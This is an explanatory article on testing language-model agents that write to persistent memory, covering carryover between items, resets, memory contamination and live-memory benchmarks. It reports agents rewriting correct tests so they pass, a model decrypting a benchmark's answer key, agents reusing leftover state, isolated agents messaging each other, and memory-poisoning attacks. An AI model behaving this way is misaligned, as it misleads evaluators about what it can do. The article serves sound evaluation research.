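# Evaluating language models that can write to persistent memory

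## How writable memory works and why it complicates testing

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, keeps nothing from one session to the next. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and each session starts with an empty context window, the text that the model can read at one time. Persistent memory is information that a model saves in one session and can read in a later one. Developers add it so that an assistant doesn't have to relearn a project's layout or a user's preferences each session. Most of the research concerns agents, which are models that work in many steps, calling tools, editing files and reading the results.

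Such memory is now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a feature of the coding agent Claude Code, on by default, that lets the model write itself notes on build commands, debugging and the user's habits. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that users have to switch on. It turns earlier conversations into memory files in the background. Evaluation methods were developed for models without such memory. When a model can write to memory during a test, its output becomes part of its later input, and one test can change the result of the next.

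### The write-and-read loop

A survey by Du (2026), *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compresses the cycle into two equations. At step t the agent receives a task xₜ, say a bug report. It searches the memory store, the file or database that holds what earlier sessions left, and retrieves the part that looks relevant, R(mₜ, xₜ), where mₜ is the content of the store at that moment. It then acts on the task and the retrieved text together:

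aₜ = π(xₜ, R(mₜ, xₜ))

Here π stands for the model with its prompt and aₜ for the action. The environment returns feedback oₜ, such as a test result, and an update rule U produces the next state of the store:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The next task meets mₜ₊₁. (Du's own versions add terms for goals and rewards.)

The update can do much more than append a line. In the algorithm of *MEMOIR* (2026), a memory system for agents on long tasks, the agent ranks the stored records against the query, answers from the best matches, adjusts each record's importance weight according to how much the answer drew on it, and then adds the new interaction. It also periodically merges clusters of similar records and retires those that newer ones supersede. Reading therefore changes the memory too, because even a question that gives the agent no new information changes the weights on its records.

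An agent's actions determine what enters the store, and the store shapes its later actions, so Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream". *Honest Lying* (2026) uses the term "memory confabulation" for one such case, in which an agent's false diagnosis of its own failure becomes part of its future context.

Developers can disable reading from memory or writing to it separately. Codex has one setting for whether a session reads existing memories and another for whether it contributes to future ones. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that some agents can only read while others can write to them, with a log of every change and the option to roll back. If a tester disables only writing, the stored memories stay fixed but can still affect the model's behavior, so this tests something different from deleting the store.

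### Forms of memory

The simplest store is a notes file that the agent loads whole. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code reads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file called MEMORY.md, whichever comes first. It opens more detailed topic files only when it needs them. Anything near the top of MEMORY.md is therefore in context for every task, whether or not it is relevant.

Larger stores keep separate records and retrieve a few by similarity. The system converts each record and each incoming task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieves the records whose numbers are closest to the task's. A bad record therefore does no harm until a later task resembles it. Du points out that the most similar record may not be the most useful one.

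Designers also choose what the records contain. A raw transcript is the unedited log of an earlier session, complete but bulky. Consolidation rewrites many past episodes into shorter general lessons, which fit easily into a prompt but may omit the conditions under which they held. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe each such rewrite as lossy. They tested consolidation on agents whose weights stay fixed while their text memory changes. Anthropic introduced a commercial version called "dreaming" in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). This scheduled process reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory store between sessions, with or without a human check before the changes take effect. Real systems mix these forms. Codex, for example, keeps files containing summaries, durable entries, recent inputs and supporting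 evidence from the original conversations.

Some systems update their weights instead of writing to a text store. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the information held in the weights parametric memory. A tester can copy, read or delete a text store, but reversing a weight update takes dedicated editing or rollback methods.

### One coding agent, three test items

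Suppose a coding agent faces three test items that look alike from outside. In each, a program file that the agent cannot edit fails a test, and the agent must deal with the failure.

In the first item, the test is out of date. The program's maintainers changed its behaviour on purpose, but the test still checks for the old behaviour, so updating the test is the right repair. The agent updates it, passes, and saves a note: "solution.py is frozen; when a test disagrees, update the test." In the second item, a function that decides how long to keep records returns 0 days for a record type missing from its list. The documentation requires 3,650 days, so the test correctly fails. The agent should leave the test alone and report the defect, but it follows its note and rewrites the test. In the third item, a permission check gives an unknown role administrator rights, and the agent again edits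 the test to make it pass.

The sequence is an illustration, but its parts, including the wording of the note, come from *The Memory Trap* by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026). They had agents maintain a note over ten legitimate repairs of stale tests, then loaded that note into fresh sessions with 50 broken safeguards like the two above. They also tried such notes on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's barely changed, so the effect of a mistaken rule in memory varies by model.

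The note's scope is too broad. Liang and colleagues write sc(H) for the situations in which a history H warrants some procedure, and sc(m) for the situations that the stored text covers. Here, sc(m) includes correct tests, which fall outside sc(H). A raw transcript is the history itself, so the two sets are the same, but an agent reading it may still infer a broader rule. In the experiments on agents that skip safety checks, Liang and colleagues found that transcripts also did harm, though usually less than the agents' own notes.

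An agent that would have handled all three items properly without the note scores 1 out of 3 when the stale test comes first, 2 out of 3 when it comes in the middle, and 3 out of 3 when it comes last. In the last case the agent still writes the bad note, but no items remain for the note to affect.

Ordinary benchmarks assume that items are independent, so how the model does on one item should not alter its chances on another. They also assume that the system which answers item 100 is the same one that answered item 1. Under those assumptions, order does not matter and a simple average describes the performance of one fixed system. Carryover, any effect of an earlier item or session on a later one, violates both assumptions. It also makes the usual error bars unreliable. The agent's two failures come from a single note, so they are closer to one observation than to two. If n items have equal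 variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 100 items and a correlation of only 0.05, the true standard error is about 2.4 times what the usual formula gives.

The effect of task order varies in practice. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, compared three task orders on six benchmarks. Without memory, accuracy varied by at most 1.6 percentage points across orders. With memory, it varied more on some benchmarks, and on some the order changed which memory configuration scored highest. The best configuration still beat the memoryless baseline under every order. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order of their agents' experiences and attribute the safety problems they found mainly to the accumulated content and less to the order in which agents encountered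 it. Shuffling items and averaging the results is therefore a sensible precaution, but it leaves most of the carryover in place.

Carryover can also occur between complete runs. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, built a question-answering system that stored its reasoning and later retrieved it by similarity to the new question. When they repeated a run from the same random starting condition, the system retrieved its own earlier conclusions. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored trace. On the dataset where questions shared the most names and entities, scores rose with each successive run in all six groups of otherwise identical runs. After the researchers corrected the fault, the score on one dataset fell from 0.2949 to 0.2282. The fault was not visible in the results table, and researchers are unlikely to look for one when scores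 rise.

Clearing the stored traces fixed that but created another problem. Each question came with its own evidence, so memories of other questions were of little use. The system could retrieve a memory for only 24% of questions, and switching recall on changed accuracy by 0.015, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.046. Son and colleagues conclude that a memory effect on a benchmark of independent items is more likely an artefact than a finding. The argument is persuasive for question answering of this kind, but less so for tests whose items share a codebase or a set of house rules, where a system can learn something useful from an earlier item. The measurements also come from only one system.

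These effects bear on validity, which is whether a score supports the claim someone draws from it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark as an operational definition, which fixes what counts as success. The coding agent's score of 1 out of 3 accurately records what happened in that order with the store open, but it is a badly wrong measure of what the model can do when it starts fresh.

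Memory also depends only partly on the model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, place it largely in the harness, the software around the model that formats past content, decides what to keep and retrieves it. When two models run in different harnesses, a gap between their scores may reflect the memory format. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and harness together. Both positions are reasonable, and they concern different claims. A fixed harness is appropriate for choosing between models, while the choice between products depends on how each performs with the harness it ships with.

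### Three scores

Fix the model, the harness and a set of test items. Three quantities are then worth keeping apart.

- **S(∅)** is the score with empty memory: the expected score when every item starts from an empty store.
- **S(m)** is the score at memory state m: the expected score when every item starts from the same stored content m, and nothing the model writes during one item reaches another.
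- **S(m₀), S(m₁), S(m₂), …** is the path of scores as memory accumulates, where mₜ is the store after t tasks or sessions and m₀ is usually empty.

For the coding agent, S(∅) is 3/3. Once the agent writes the bad note to the store, the path drops to S(m) = 1/3, because the agent still repairs the stale test correctly but mishandles the other two items. A live-memory run, in which the agent keeps reading and writing between items, scores only one item at each point on this path. It scores the first item at m₀, the second at m₁ and the third at m₂, so the average mixes three memory states. If the stale test comes last, the run can return a perfect score and still leave behind a store with which the agent would fail two of the three items.

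S(m) depends on what m contains. *Magnolia* (2026), an agent framework for computational chemistry, shows this on a small scale. In one replayed task, two runs of one model without memory met 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while all four runs with the project's memory met all 10. The runs without memory missed project conventions that the model could not have worked out from chemistry. In another episode, the memory contained an outdated protocol setting, and the agent reproduced it, meeting 11 or 12 of 13 checks until someone corrected the entry.

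The notes a model writes also depend on task order and random sampling. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) therefore averages five runs for nearly every system with memory and shuffles the items where the task allows it. It runs the memoryless baseline only once because order cannot affect it. But a model's answers also vary between attempts at the same item, so the result of a single baseline run is still noisy.

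Most disputes about "the" score of a model with memory confuse two of these quantities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave several models full control of their own memory over 400 steps of abstract visual puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, reached a peak of 58%, and ended at 48%. Someone who compares the final score with S(∅) will report that memory helped by 8 points, while someone who compares it with the peak will report that memory is decaying and the score has fallen by 10. Both are right. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then down to 18%, so a test at the peak would have recorded a gain of 12 points and a test at the end a loss of 10. Because a peak is the highest of several noisy readings, it somewhat overstates how well the model was doing. Al-Tawaha and colleagues make a similar point about safety, which they treat as a trajectory that can't be judged from any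 single memory state.

### Memory contamination, leaked questions and planted records

In AI evaluation, "contamination" usually means that a model's training data contains test questions or their answers, so the model can recall what it should work out. The leaked information is in the weights before the test begins, so emptying the memory store doesn't remove it, and it can inflate S(∅) as easily as S(m).

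Memory contamination occurs when content in the store distorts later behaviour or scores. Here, the model wrote that content itself, without an attacker. Contamination can raise scores, as in Son and colleagues' repeated runs, or lower them, as with the coding agent. Son and colleagues' case comes close to the older problem because the store contained answers to the test questions, but the system had put them there itself. They propose querying the store with the evaluation questions before the run and treating any hit above the retrieval threshold as contamination.

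Memory poisoning is an attack in which someone plants records or instructions in an agent's memory store. Liang and colleagues stress that the failures they describe need no attacker. Every interaction was benign and the agent wrote its own notes, so a filter for malicious content would find nothing. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an office assistant at a medical practice that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and, months later, copies them into a reply to another diabetic patient. Some attacks are harder to distinguish from such mistakes. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites attacks in which an adversary feeds an agent experiences that are each correct and relies on the agent to turn them into an over-general rule. The resulting text could look exactly like an innocent mistake, and only the history of how it was produced would distinguish the two.

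### Three views of how to test

Researchers disagree about what should happen to the store during a test. Some would clear it before every test, because S(∅) is the only score that does not depend on what the model wrote earlier. Others would leave it writable and test the model while it learns, because users will be using the model as its memory changes. *PAST-Bench* (2026) does this by grading sequences of related tasks. A third group would freeze the store at a chosen moment and compare S(m) with S(∅) on the same items, so that any difference comes from the stored content.

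## The case for clearing memory before every test

Standard guidance for agent benchmarks is to start every item from a clean state. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, include a checklist item on clearing all old data and state before each task, so that tasks stay independent. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for a fresh file system or database for every trial. Anthropic likewise advises developers to isolate each trial. This advice is mostly about files and databases, but a memory store is also state that can carry over, and the reasons for clearing it are the same.

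### What an empty store guarantees

If memory is cleared before each item, the coding agent from the earlier example scores 3 out of 3 in any order, because the reset erases its bad note before the next item begins. The average then estimates S(∅), and carryover no longer distorts the error bars.

Statistics that combine repeated attempts also depend on clearing memory, which keeps the attempts independent. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that the benchmark τ-bench uses pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three independent attempts with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. Suppose instead that the first attempt leaves a note that makes the other two succeed if it succeeded and fail if it failed. Each attempt still succeeds 75% of the time, but the chance that all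 three succeed rises to 75%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) falls from about 98% to 75%. An evaluator who assumes independence and puts 0.75 into the usual formulas gets both numbers wrong.

Clearing memory also yields more observations from the same number of runs. If earlier runs can affect later ones, Casheekar and Tangirala say the evaluator should either model the dependence or count the connected runs as one unit. Without such a model, a hundred items answered in sequence without clearing count as one observation instead of a hundred, and the evaluator has to run the whole sequence several times to get an error bar.

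The advantage of an empty store over a frozen snapshot is that no model has written to it. Both are repeatable, since a tester can reload the snapshot as often as needed, but the snapshot's contents depend on the model, harness and sequence of tasks that produced them. Giving that snapshot to a second model tests how well the second model copes with the first one's notes. Letting each model use its own store compares their histories along with the models. An empty store avoids both problems, and two laboratories can use it without exchanging files.

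Zhu, Sun and colleagues take this argument further and defend a common harness. They compare model evaluation to a wind tunnel, where engineers hold the air's density, temperature and speed constant so that only the wing varies. They want every model in a comparison to receive its history in the same format and under the same rules for what to keep. A model that solves a long task when the harness retrieves relevant earlier messages may fail when the harness drops the oldest ones. Without such controls, they argue, scores reflect the model's surroundings and the time of the test as well as the model itself.

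The gap between two models' scores can depend partly on the token limit a tester chooses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a harness for BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. The harness summarises the conversation once it reaches 50,000 tokens (word fragments), which lets an agent keep working far beyond its context window. Raising the total limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens substantially improved Opus 4.6's results on very hard questions, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a larger limit. Emptying the store before each question would not remove this effect, because the summaries are written while the agent works on a question. To attribute a score to the model, a tester needs a fixed harness as well as an empty store.

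### How a harness isolates an item

In the basic cycle, the harness creates a fresh environment and loads the task's starting files. It records each action and observation while the agent works. It then checks the result in the environment itself, for instance by reading a mail server's log to see whether the agent sent an email. After the check, it discards the environment.

*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents manage memory over several sessions, runs each working agent in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own file system. The agent can write only to the current task's files. The container doesn't hold the hidden checks, reference solutions or logs, so the agent can't stumble on them. If the harness can't set up the isolation, it records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. Early results, some from runs without isolation, were unstable.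 One baseline scored about 0.73 before the isolation fix and 0.59 in a later isolated run, and the benchmark's developers discarded both figures. Chance may explain part of the gap, since the second figure came from an intermediate table for one seed, but a baseline that varies this much is hardly usable in a memory benchmark. The isolation covers only files, because the container needs a network connection to reach the model.

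Evaluators have good reason to clear memory even for an agent that has never exploited state left over from earlier tests. An audit of the AutoLab tasks in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) found that some agents solved tasks honestly even though a shortcut to the score was available, and the shortcut remained available to the next agent. Of the 24 tasks with such openings, 19 had them because of hidden state or faults in the evaluation pipeline. The recommended repairs include preventing one trial from reusing another's state.

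A reset can also come too early. Casheekar and Tangirala showed this with pairs of recorded runs, A and B, that replayed fixed tool calls without querying a model. Both runs had fresh task files but used the same service. Run A sent the service a request to store a value and ended as soon as the service acknowledged it. The service then made the change after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Run B set the service to its own starting value and passed if that value was still there at the end. With any delay above zero, A's late write overwrote B's value and B failed. This happened in 150 of 200 pairs. B failed in none of the pairs when the researchers gave each run its own compartment in the service, or when they waited for A's write to finish, restored the starting value and checked it before B began.

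The researchers added the delays deliberately, so the 150 failures don't show how common the problem is. But the mechanism also applies to memory. Codex writes its memory files in the background after a conversation, so if a harness deletes the store as soon as an item ends, a new memory file may appear there a minute later. The safe order is to stop the background process or wait for it to finish, clear the store, and then confirm that it is empty.

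### What the reset has to cover

Casheekar and Tangirala list ways one run can affect another: running processes, queues, credentials, shared stores, external accounts, public artefacts and retained memory. For a model that writes to memory, a full reset has to cover at least the following.

- The model's notes, together with any search index or database built from them. Deleting a notes file achieves little if the harness retrieves from a separate copy.
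- Working files and their history. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the log of past changes to the code, from earlier trials. Even names can matter: Microsoft (2026), in advice to developers of extensions, warns that user names and directory names in a test environment can skew an agent's behaviour.
- Caches and hardware memory. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, which left correct answers in the processor's memory, where agents could read them.
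- Conversation summaries. A summary that the harness makes within an item is part of how the agent works, but if the session stays open, the summary carries the item into the next one.
- Stores shared between users or between experimental arms. If the arm with memory writes to a store that the no-memory baseline can read, the baseline is no longer a baseline.
- Accounts, online services and web pages that the model can write to. Deleting the agent's container has no effect on these.

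Few benchmarks document all of this. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks and security evaluations. Eight state explicitly what they reset or deliberately keep, but only three give explicit evidence that runs can be counted separately. The other seven describe some reset or fresh set-up but do not fully specify what it covers or how to check that it worked. For example, WebArena restores the websites it hosts for the agent, but its documentation does not cover state outside those sites. A single reviewer classified the benchmarks using only public sources, so some may be better isolated than their papers show.

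### When several users share one store

Memory shared between users can cause errors even when no entry in it looks wrong. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that serve several people from one memory. In its running example, a user of a clinical-records agent asks for the number of patients last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. Later, another user asks the same question but means the calendar year. The agent silently applies the first user's definition and returns a wrong count.

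The researchers wrote such conventions by hand. Some redefined a term, others set a rule for handling data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers, and others prescribed a procedure, such as counting each patient only once. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks from a later user and ran each pair three times. The earlier exchange changed the later user's result in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital datasets, where the agent retrieved stored records, and in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace, where it read the full message history. The effect also varied with the form of the store, as data-handling rules caused problems in about two thirds of the hospital runs but only a fifth of the Slack runs, where most outputs were plain text.

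These rates don't estimate how often colleagues sharing an assistant would get wrong answers. Yang and colleagues chose conventions and tasks that were likely to collide, and kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the extra exchange, so the stored memory could only make results worse. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The experiment does establish that an ordinary, correct exchange with one user can easily spoil another user's result.

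Yang and colleagues also had a model strip user-specific conventions from each exchange before it was stored. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital datasets. The hospital agent's memory includes working code as well as conversation, and cleaning up text protects less well against conventions written into code. For a test, it's simpler to give every user and every experimental arm a separate store.

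### Traces on the open web

Evaluators can delete an agent's container, but they can't delete pages the agent has created on other people's websites. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that such pages had affected its BrowseComp runs with Claude Opus 4.6. Some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into permanent pages, so when an agent typed in part of a puzzle or a guess at its solution, later agents could find it. One agent correctly concluded that other AI agents had left these pages while searching for the same puzzle.

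The traces held earlier guesses and fragments of the question, not answers, and it is unclear whether they changed any scores. A guess could save a later agent time or lead it to repeat a mistake. Agents working on the same question are likely to run similar searches, so they are more likely to find each other's traces, and each new run can add more. An agent with no memory store of its own can therefore still write to a kind of persistent memory that nobody can reliably clear.

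Anthropic's investigation also found a problem separate from the search traces, in which the model reached the right answer by an unintended route, mainly through benchmark material that had leaked onto the web. The improved detection flagged 3 of the 1,266 questions (0.24%) with a single agent and 11 (0.87%) when one agent delegated the work to several others. The system card's counts cover unintended solutions in general, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* ties these rates to runs in which the model suspected a test and went looking for the benchmark. The model identified BrowseComp and decrypted its answer key in only two cases.

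The corrections were small, lowering each score by three questions. For the single agent, Anthropic marked the three solutions wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the group of agents, it blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 questions. The agents still solved 8 of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The single agent's correction may be slightly too large, since Anthropic did not rerun the questions it marked wrong. Neither correction adjusts for the search traces.

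An evaluator can also overlook routes between runs other than web pages. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an incident report in which the UK AI Security Institute found that one agent had left instructions and files that agents in later runs of the same evaluation found and used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation of July 2026 exchanged messages on a shared board. These incidents don't show how often isolation fails, but they do show that giving each run its own sandbox doesn't guarantee isolation.

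One remedy is to replace the live web with a saved copy. BrowseComp-Plus does this for BrowseComp, and reports that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. A saved copy keeps the questions answerable and prevents agents from writing to public pages. It also makes the test less like real browsing, and critics of clearing memory object to this kind of trade-off.

### The cleared model is not the one people use

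After six months of use, a coding assistant with persistent memory has six months of notes. A test that deletes them measures a product that its user will never use again. Anthropic recommends a clean environment and, in the same paragraph, a test agent that works roughly as it does in production. Microsoft also wants the environment to be both clean and representative of the users' own. These goals are in tension for an agent with persistent memory, because an empty store represents the first day of use and hardly any day after it. Some behaviour appears only when the model has memory to read, so a test that starts with cleared memory can't detect it.

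Zhu, Sun and colleagues accept that a controlled environment is less realistic. They compare evaluation to a written examination, which can't reproduce every situation at work but does allow a fair comparison of candidates, and they add that a candidate who fails the examination is unlikely to succeed on the job. That last claim is doubtful for systems that use memory. The chemistry agent described earlier met every check with the project's memory and fewer than half without it, so a test that cleared its memory would have failed a system that did the job well.

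Any claim about the effect of memory needs a baseline score measured with memory cleared. Yang and colleagues could attribute changed answers to the shared store only because they also ran the later users' tasks without the earlier exchange in it. Claude Opus 4.8's high cheating rate with a bad note in memory would be hard to interpret without the much lower rate it showed before the note was there. The baseline has to use the same tasks and harness, and start with an empty store. If traces of earlier runs remain in the store, the measured effect of memory may be too small, too large or of the wrong sign.

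Casheekar and Tangirala base the decision to clear memory on what the evaluation claims to measure. If it claims to measure performance from a fresh state, anything inherited from an earlier run changes the task. If persistence is part of the task, the evaluator should keep the memory and evaluate the whole connected stream. An evaluator who wants to know whether months of notes have made the assistant better or worse still needs S(∅), the result with empty memory, even if no user will ever see the assistant in that state again.

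## The case for testing a model while it learns

Developers give a model memory so that its behaviour will change over time. A test that erases the memory before every item prevents that change, so it can't detect whether the model learns from its work. Supporters of live-memory runs accept that carryover makes test items depend on each other, but they consider carryover the ability under test. In their view, removing it makes the items independent but means the test no longer measures that ability.

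*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 rounds of the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. The model solved 19% with an empty store and 99% when it could save material from one puzzle to the next. Early in the sequence, it wrote and saved a short Python program that tries every combination, then reused it for later puzzles. The 99% result would be relevant to someone with a hundred such puzzles to solve.

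Some tasks make sense only if the agent has memory. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that buys a camera body in one session and has to choose a compatible lens in the next. If the agent doesn't remember which body it bought, it can only guess which lens will fit.

### Answer first, write afterwards

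The usual live-memory run repeats three steps for each item.

1. The model reads the task xₜ and the current store mₜ, and gives its answer.
2. The harness fixes the answer and scores it.
3. Only then may anything about the item enter the store, which becomes mₜ₊₁.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, have the model answer each item before writing to memory in their sequential tests, and Suzgun and colleagues do the same in one version of their method. With this order, mₜ contains only what the model took from earlier items, so each item is new when the model answers it, and the model can still learn from it afterwards. If the model wrote to memory first, the update could include the correct answer or the grader's verdict, and the score would measure whether the model can copy from its notes.

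A second version of Dynamic Cheatsheet revises the store before answering each question instead of afterward. It looks up the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, then revises the store to suit the new question. This doesn't leak the correct answer, because the question comes without it. But the model gets one more pass over the question than the memoryless baseline does. On one mathematics exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1,035 tokens with this version and 494 with an empty store, so some of the gain may come from extra work on the problem.

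Having the model answer an item before learning from it protects that item only the first time it appears. If the same question or a close copy returns later, the memory store may already contain the solution.

### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

Each task in MemoryArena, a benchmark by He et al., is a chain of subtasks like the camera purchase. The memory store is empty at the start of each task. After every subtask, the memory system adds the agent's actions and observations to the store, and the agent carries the updated memory into its next session. Because tasks are independent of each other, even though the subtasks within them are not, an evaluator can calculate ordinary error bars by counting each task as one observation.

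There are four kinds of task. In 150 shopping tasks, the agent makes six purchases that have to fit together. In 270 travel tasks, five to eight people join one traveller's trip in turn, with requests such as having dinner where an earlier member is eating. Another 256 are web searches that add one condition at a time. He and colleagues left out questions that an agent could answer in a single interaction. The remaining 60 follow chains of intermediate results from research papers in mathematics and physics.

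Most systems did badly. With its full history in context, GPT-5.1-mini got 58% of individual purchases right but only about 1% of complete bundles. No system got a whole travel plan right. External memory helped on web search, where the history of a single subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens. The same agent succeeded on 6% of tasks with its full history and on 28% with a keyword search over past sessions. In shopping, all eight external memory systems led to fewer correct purchases than the full history did. These results date from February 2026 and come mostly from one small model, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

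The share of correct subtasks also fell as the chains grew longer, which He and colleagues interpret as a failure to keep track of the task across sessions. That is plausible, but the design doesn't separate memory failures from other causes of error. The main results include no run with an empty store and none in which the agent receives the correct answers to all the earlier subtasks. Later subtasks may be harder, and an agent that buys the wrong camera may then buy the wrong lens even if it remembers the camera perfectly.

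### Agents over 50 to 200 sessions

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) does separate these causes. It tests ten memory systems with six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. A program generates each history from scripted conversations on topics such as a user's budget and diet or the decisions on a software project. Some facts never change, and others are revised several times. The program also adds similar facts that an agent could confuse with these.

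The main runs last 50 sessions and have ten checkpoints, the first after session 8. At each checkpoint the agent can read its memory but not change it, and a fixed rule scores its answers to a set of questions against a key. The memory stores the conversations but never the test questions or answers, so the researchers can ask the same questions at every checkpoint without teaching the agent anything.

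To locate a failure, they ask the questions under three conditions. The agent first uses its own store and retrieval, then gets perfect retrieval from the same store, and finally gets the relevant passages of the original conversations. Suppose accuracy is 50%, 70% and 90%, respectively. Retrieval then accounts for 20 points of error, and writing accounts for another 20 because the facts were in the conversations but not in usable form in the store. The model answered the remaining 10% of questions wrongly even when given the relevant passages.

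No memory system did best on every kind of failure. A simple store that keeps the raw text and retrieves similar passages lost no facts, but its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 points between session 8 and session 50, because retrieval returned similar entries instead of the right one. The drop was the same with gpt-4o-mini and the much newer gpt-6-luna, since a better model is little help if it never sees the right passage. The choice of model mattered a great deal when the model wrote its own notes. By the end, gpt-4o-mini's notes had lost 76% of the facts and gpt-6-luna's only 9%.

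The decline was often hard to see from the replies, because agents using the raw-text store seldom abstained and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. However, the instruction to reply with only a value discouraged abstaining. Accuracy was even lower when the agent had to work out that a task, such as drafting an email to "my gym", required a stored fact.

Because the conversations are scripted, a mistake the agent makes at one checkpoint does not affect later sessions. The study therefore measures how well an agent remembers over a long deployment, not whether it gets better at its work.

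### Lessons gathered across a test set

Researchers test whether an agent improves by running an ordinary test set in sequence and letting the agent keep lessons from earlier questions. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the same model serves as a generator, which answers each question using the store of lessons, and as a curator, which keeps, corrects or deletes entries, favouring short strategies and pieces of code over full transcripts. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) adds a reflector, which extracts lessons from successes and errors before the curator files them. ACE's store is a list of separate entries, each with counters for how often it helped or misled the model. Ordinary code merges new entries into the list, so the model never has to rewrite the whole store.

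What these systems learn depends on the feedback they get after each answer. Suzgun and colleagues' curator isn't given the correct answers, so it has to judge the work on its own. That is easy in the Game of 24, where simple arithmetic shows whether an expression equals 24, but much harder for a graduate-level chemistry question. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran both methods with and without the correct answers on two financial benchmarks. FiNER asks for labels for items in company filings, and Formula asks for calculations. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy, in percent, when it learned during the test.

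| Method | Sees correct answers | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | yes | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | no | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE | yes | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE | no | 67.3 | 78.5 |

In three of the four comparisons, whether memory helps or hurts depends on whether the system is given the correct answers. The exception is ACE on Formula, which gains 11 points without them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can pollute the memory store when feedback is unreliable. A report that "ACE improves accuracy on FiNER by six points" is true only if someone corrects the system after every item.

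### Feedback that enters the store

A test can fairly let correct answers into the memory store if users will supply them too. An accountant who corrects an assistant's labels every day provides this kind of feedback. If the test provides it but users won't, the score measures supervised learning, while readers take it as evidence that the model learns on its own.

Pass-or-fail feedback alone can also reveal a lot once items repeat. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the subject guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options. It records whether each guess passed, keeps a correct answer and never repeats a wrong one. Its chance of being right is 25% at the first encounter, 50% at the second, 75% at the third and 100% at the fourth. Crossing off options is enough to produce this curve, which looks like steady learning.

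As a control, evaluators should withhold every signal that the agent wouldn't receive in use. A coding agent normally sees error messages and the results of visible tests, so these can stay, but the grader's verdict and hidden tests should not reach its memory. If it isn't clear what feedback users will provide, running the test with and without that feedback, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues did, shows how much of the gain depends on it.

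### Near-duplicate items

GPT-4o scored 99% on the Game of 24, but one program solves all 100 puzzles. Once the model had saved that program, the remaining puzzles tested little more than whether it could find and run it again. Writing the program was a real achievement, but GPT-4o only had to do it once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept doing the arithmetic by hand, improved only from 10% to 14%.

The length of the test also affects such a score. Suppose the model solves 19% of puzzles before it saves the program and all of them afterward. If it saves the program after k puzzles in a test of n, its expected score is 1 − 0.81k/n. A score of 99% on 100 puzzles is consistent with saving the program after the first puzzle. Saving it at the same point would give about 92% on a test of 10 puzzles and 99.9% on a test of 1,000.

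The gains were smaller and less consistent on more varied questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 57.1% both with an empty store and with the retrieval version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 60.1% to 68.7%.

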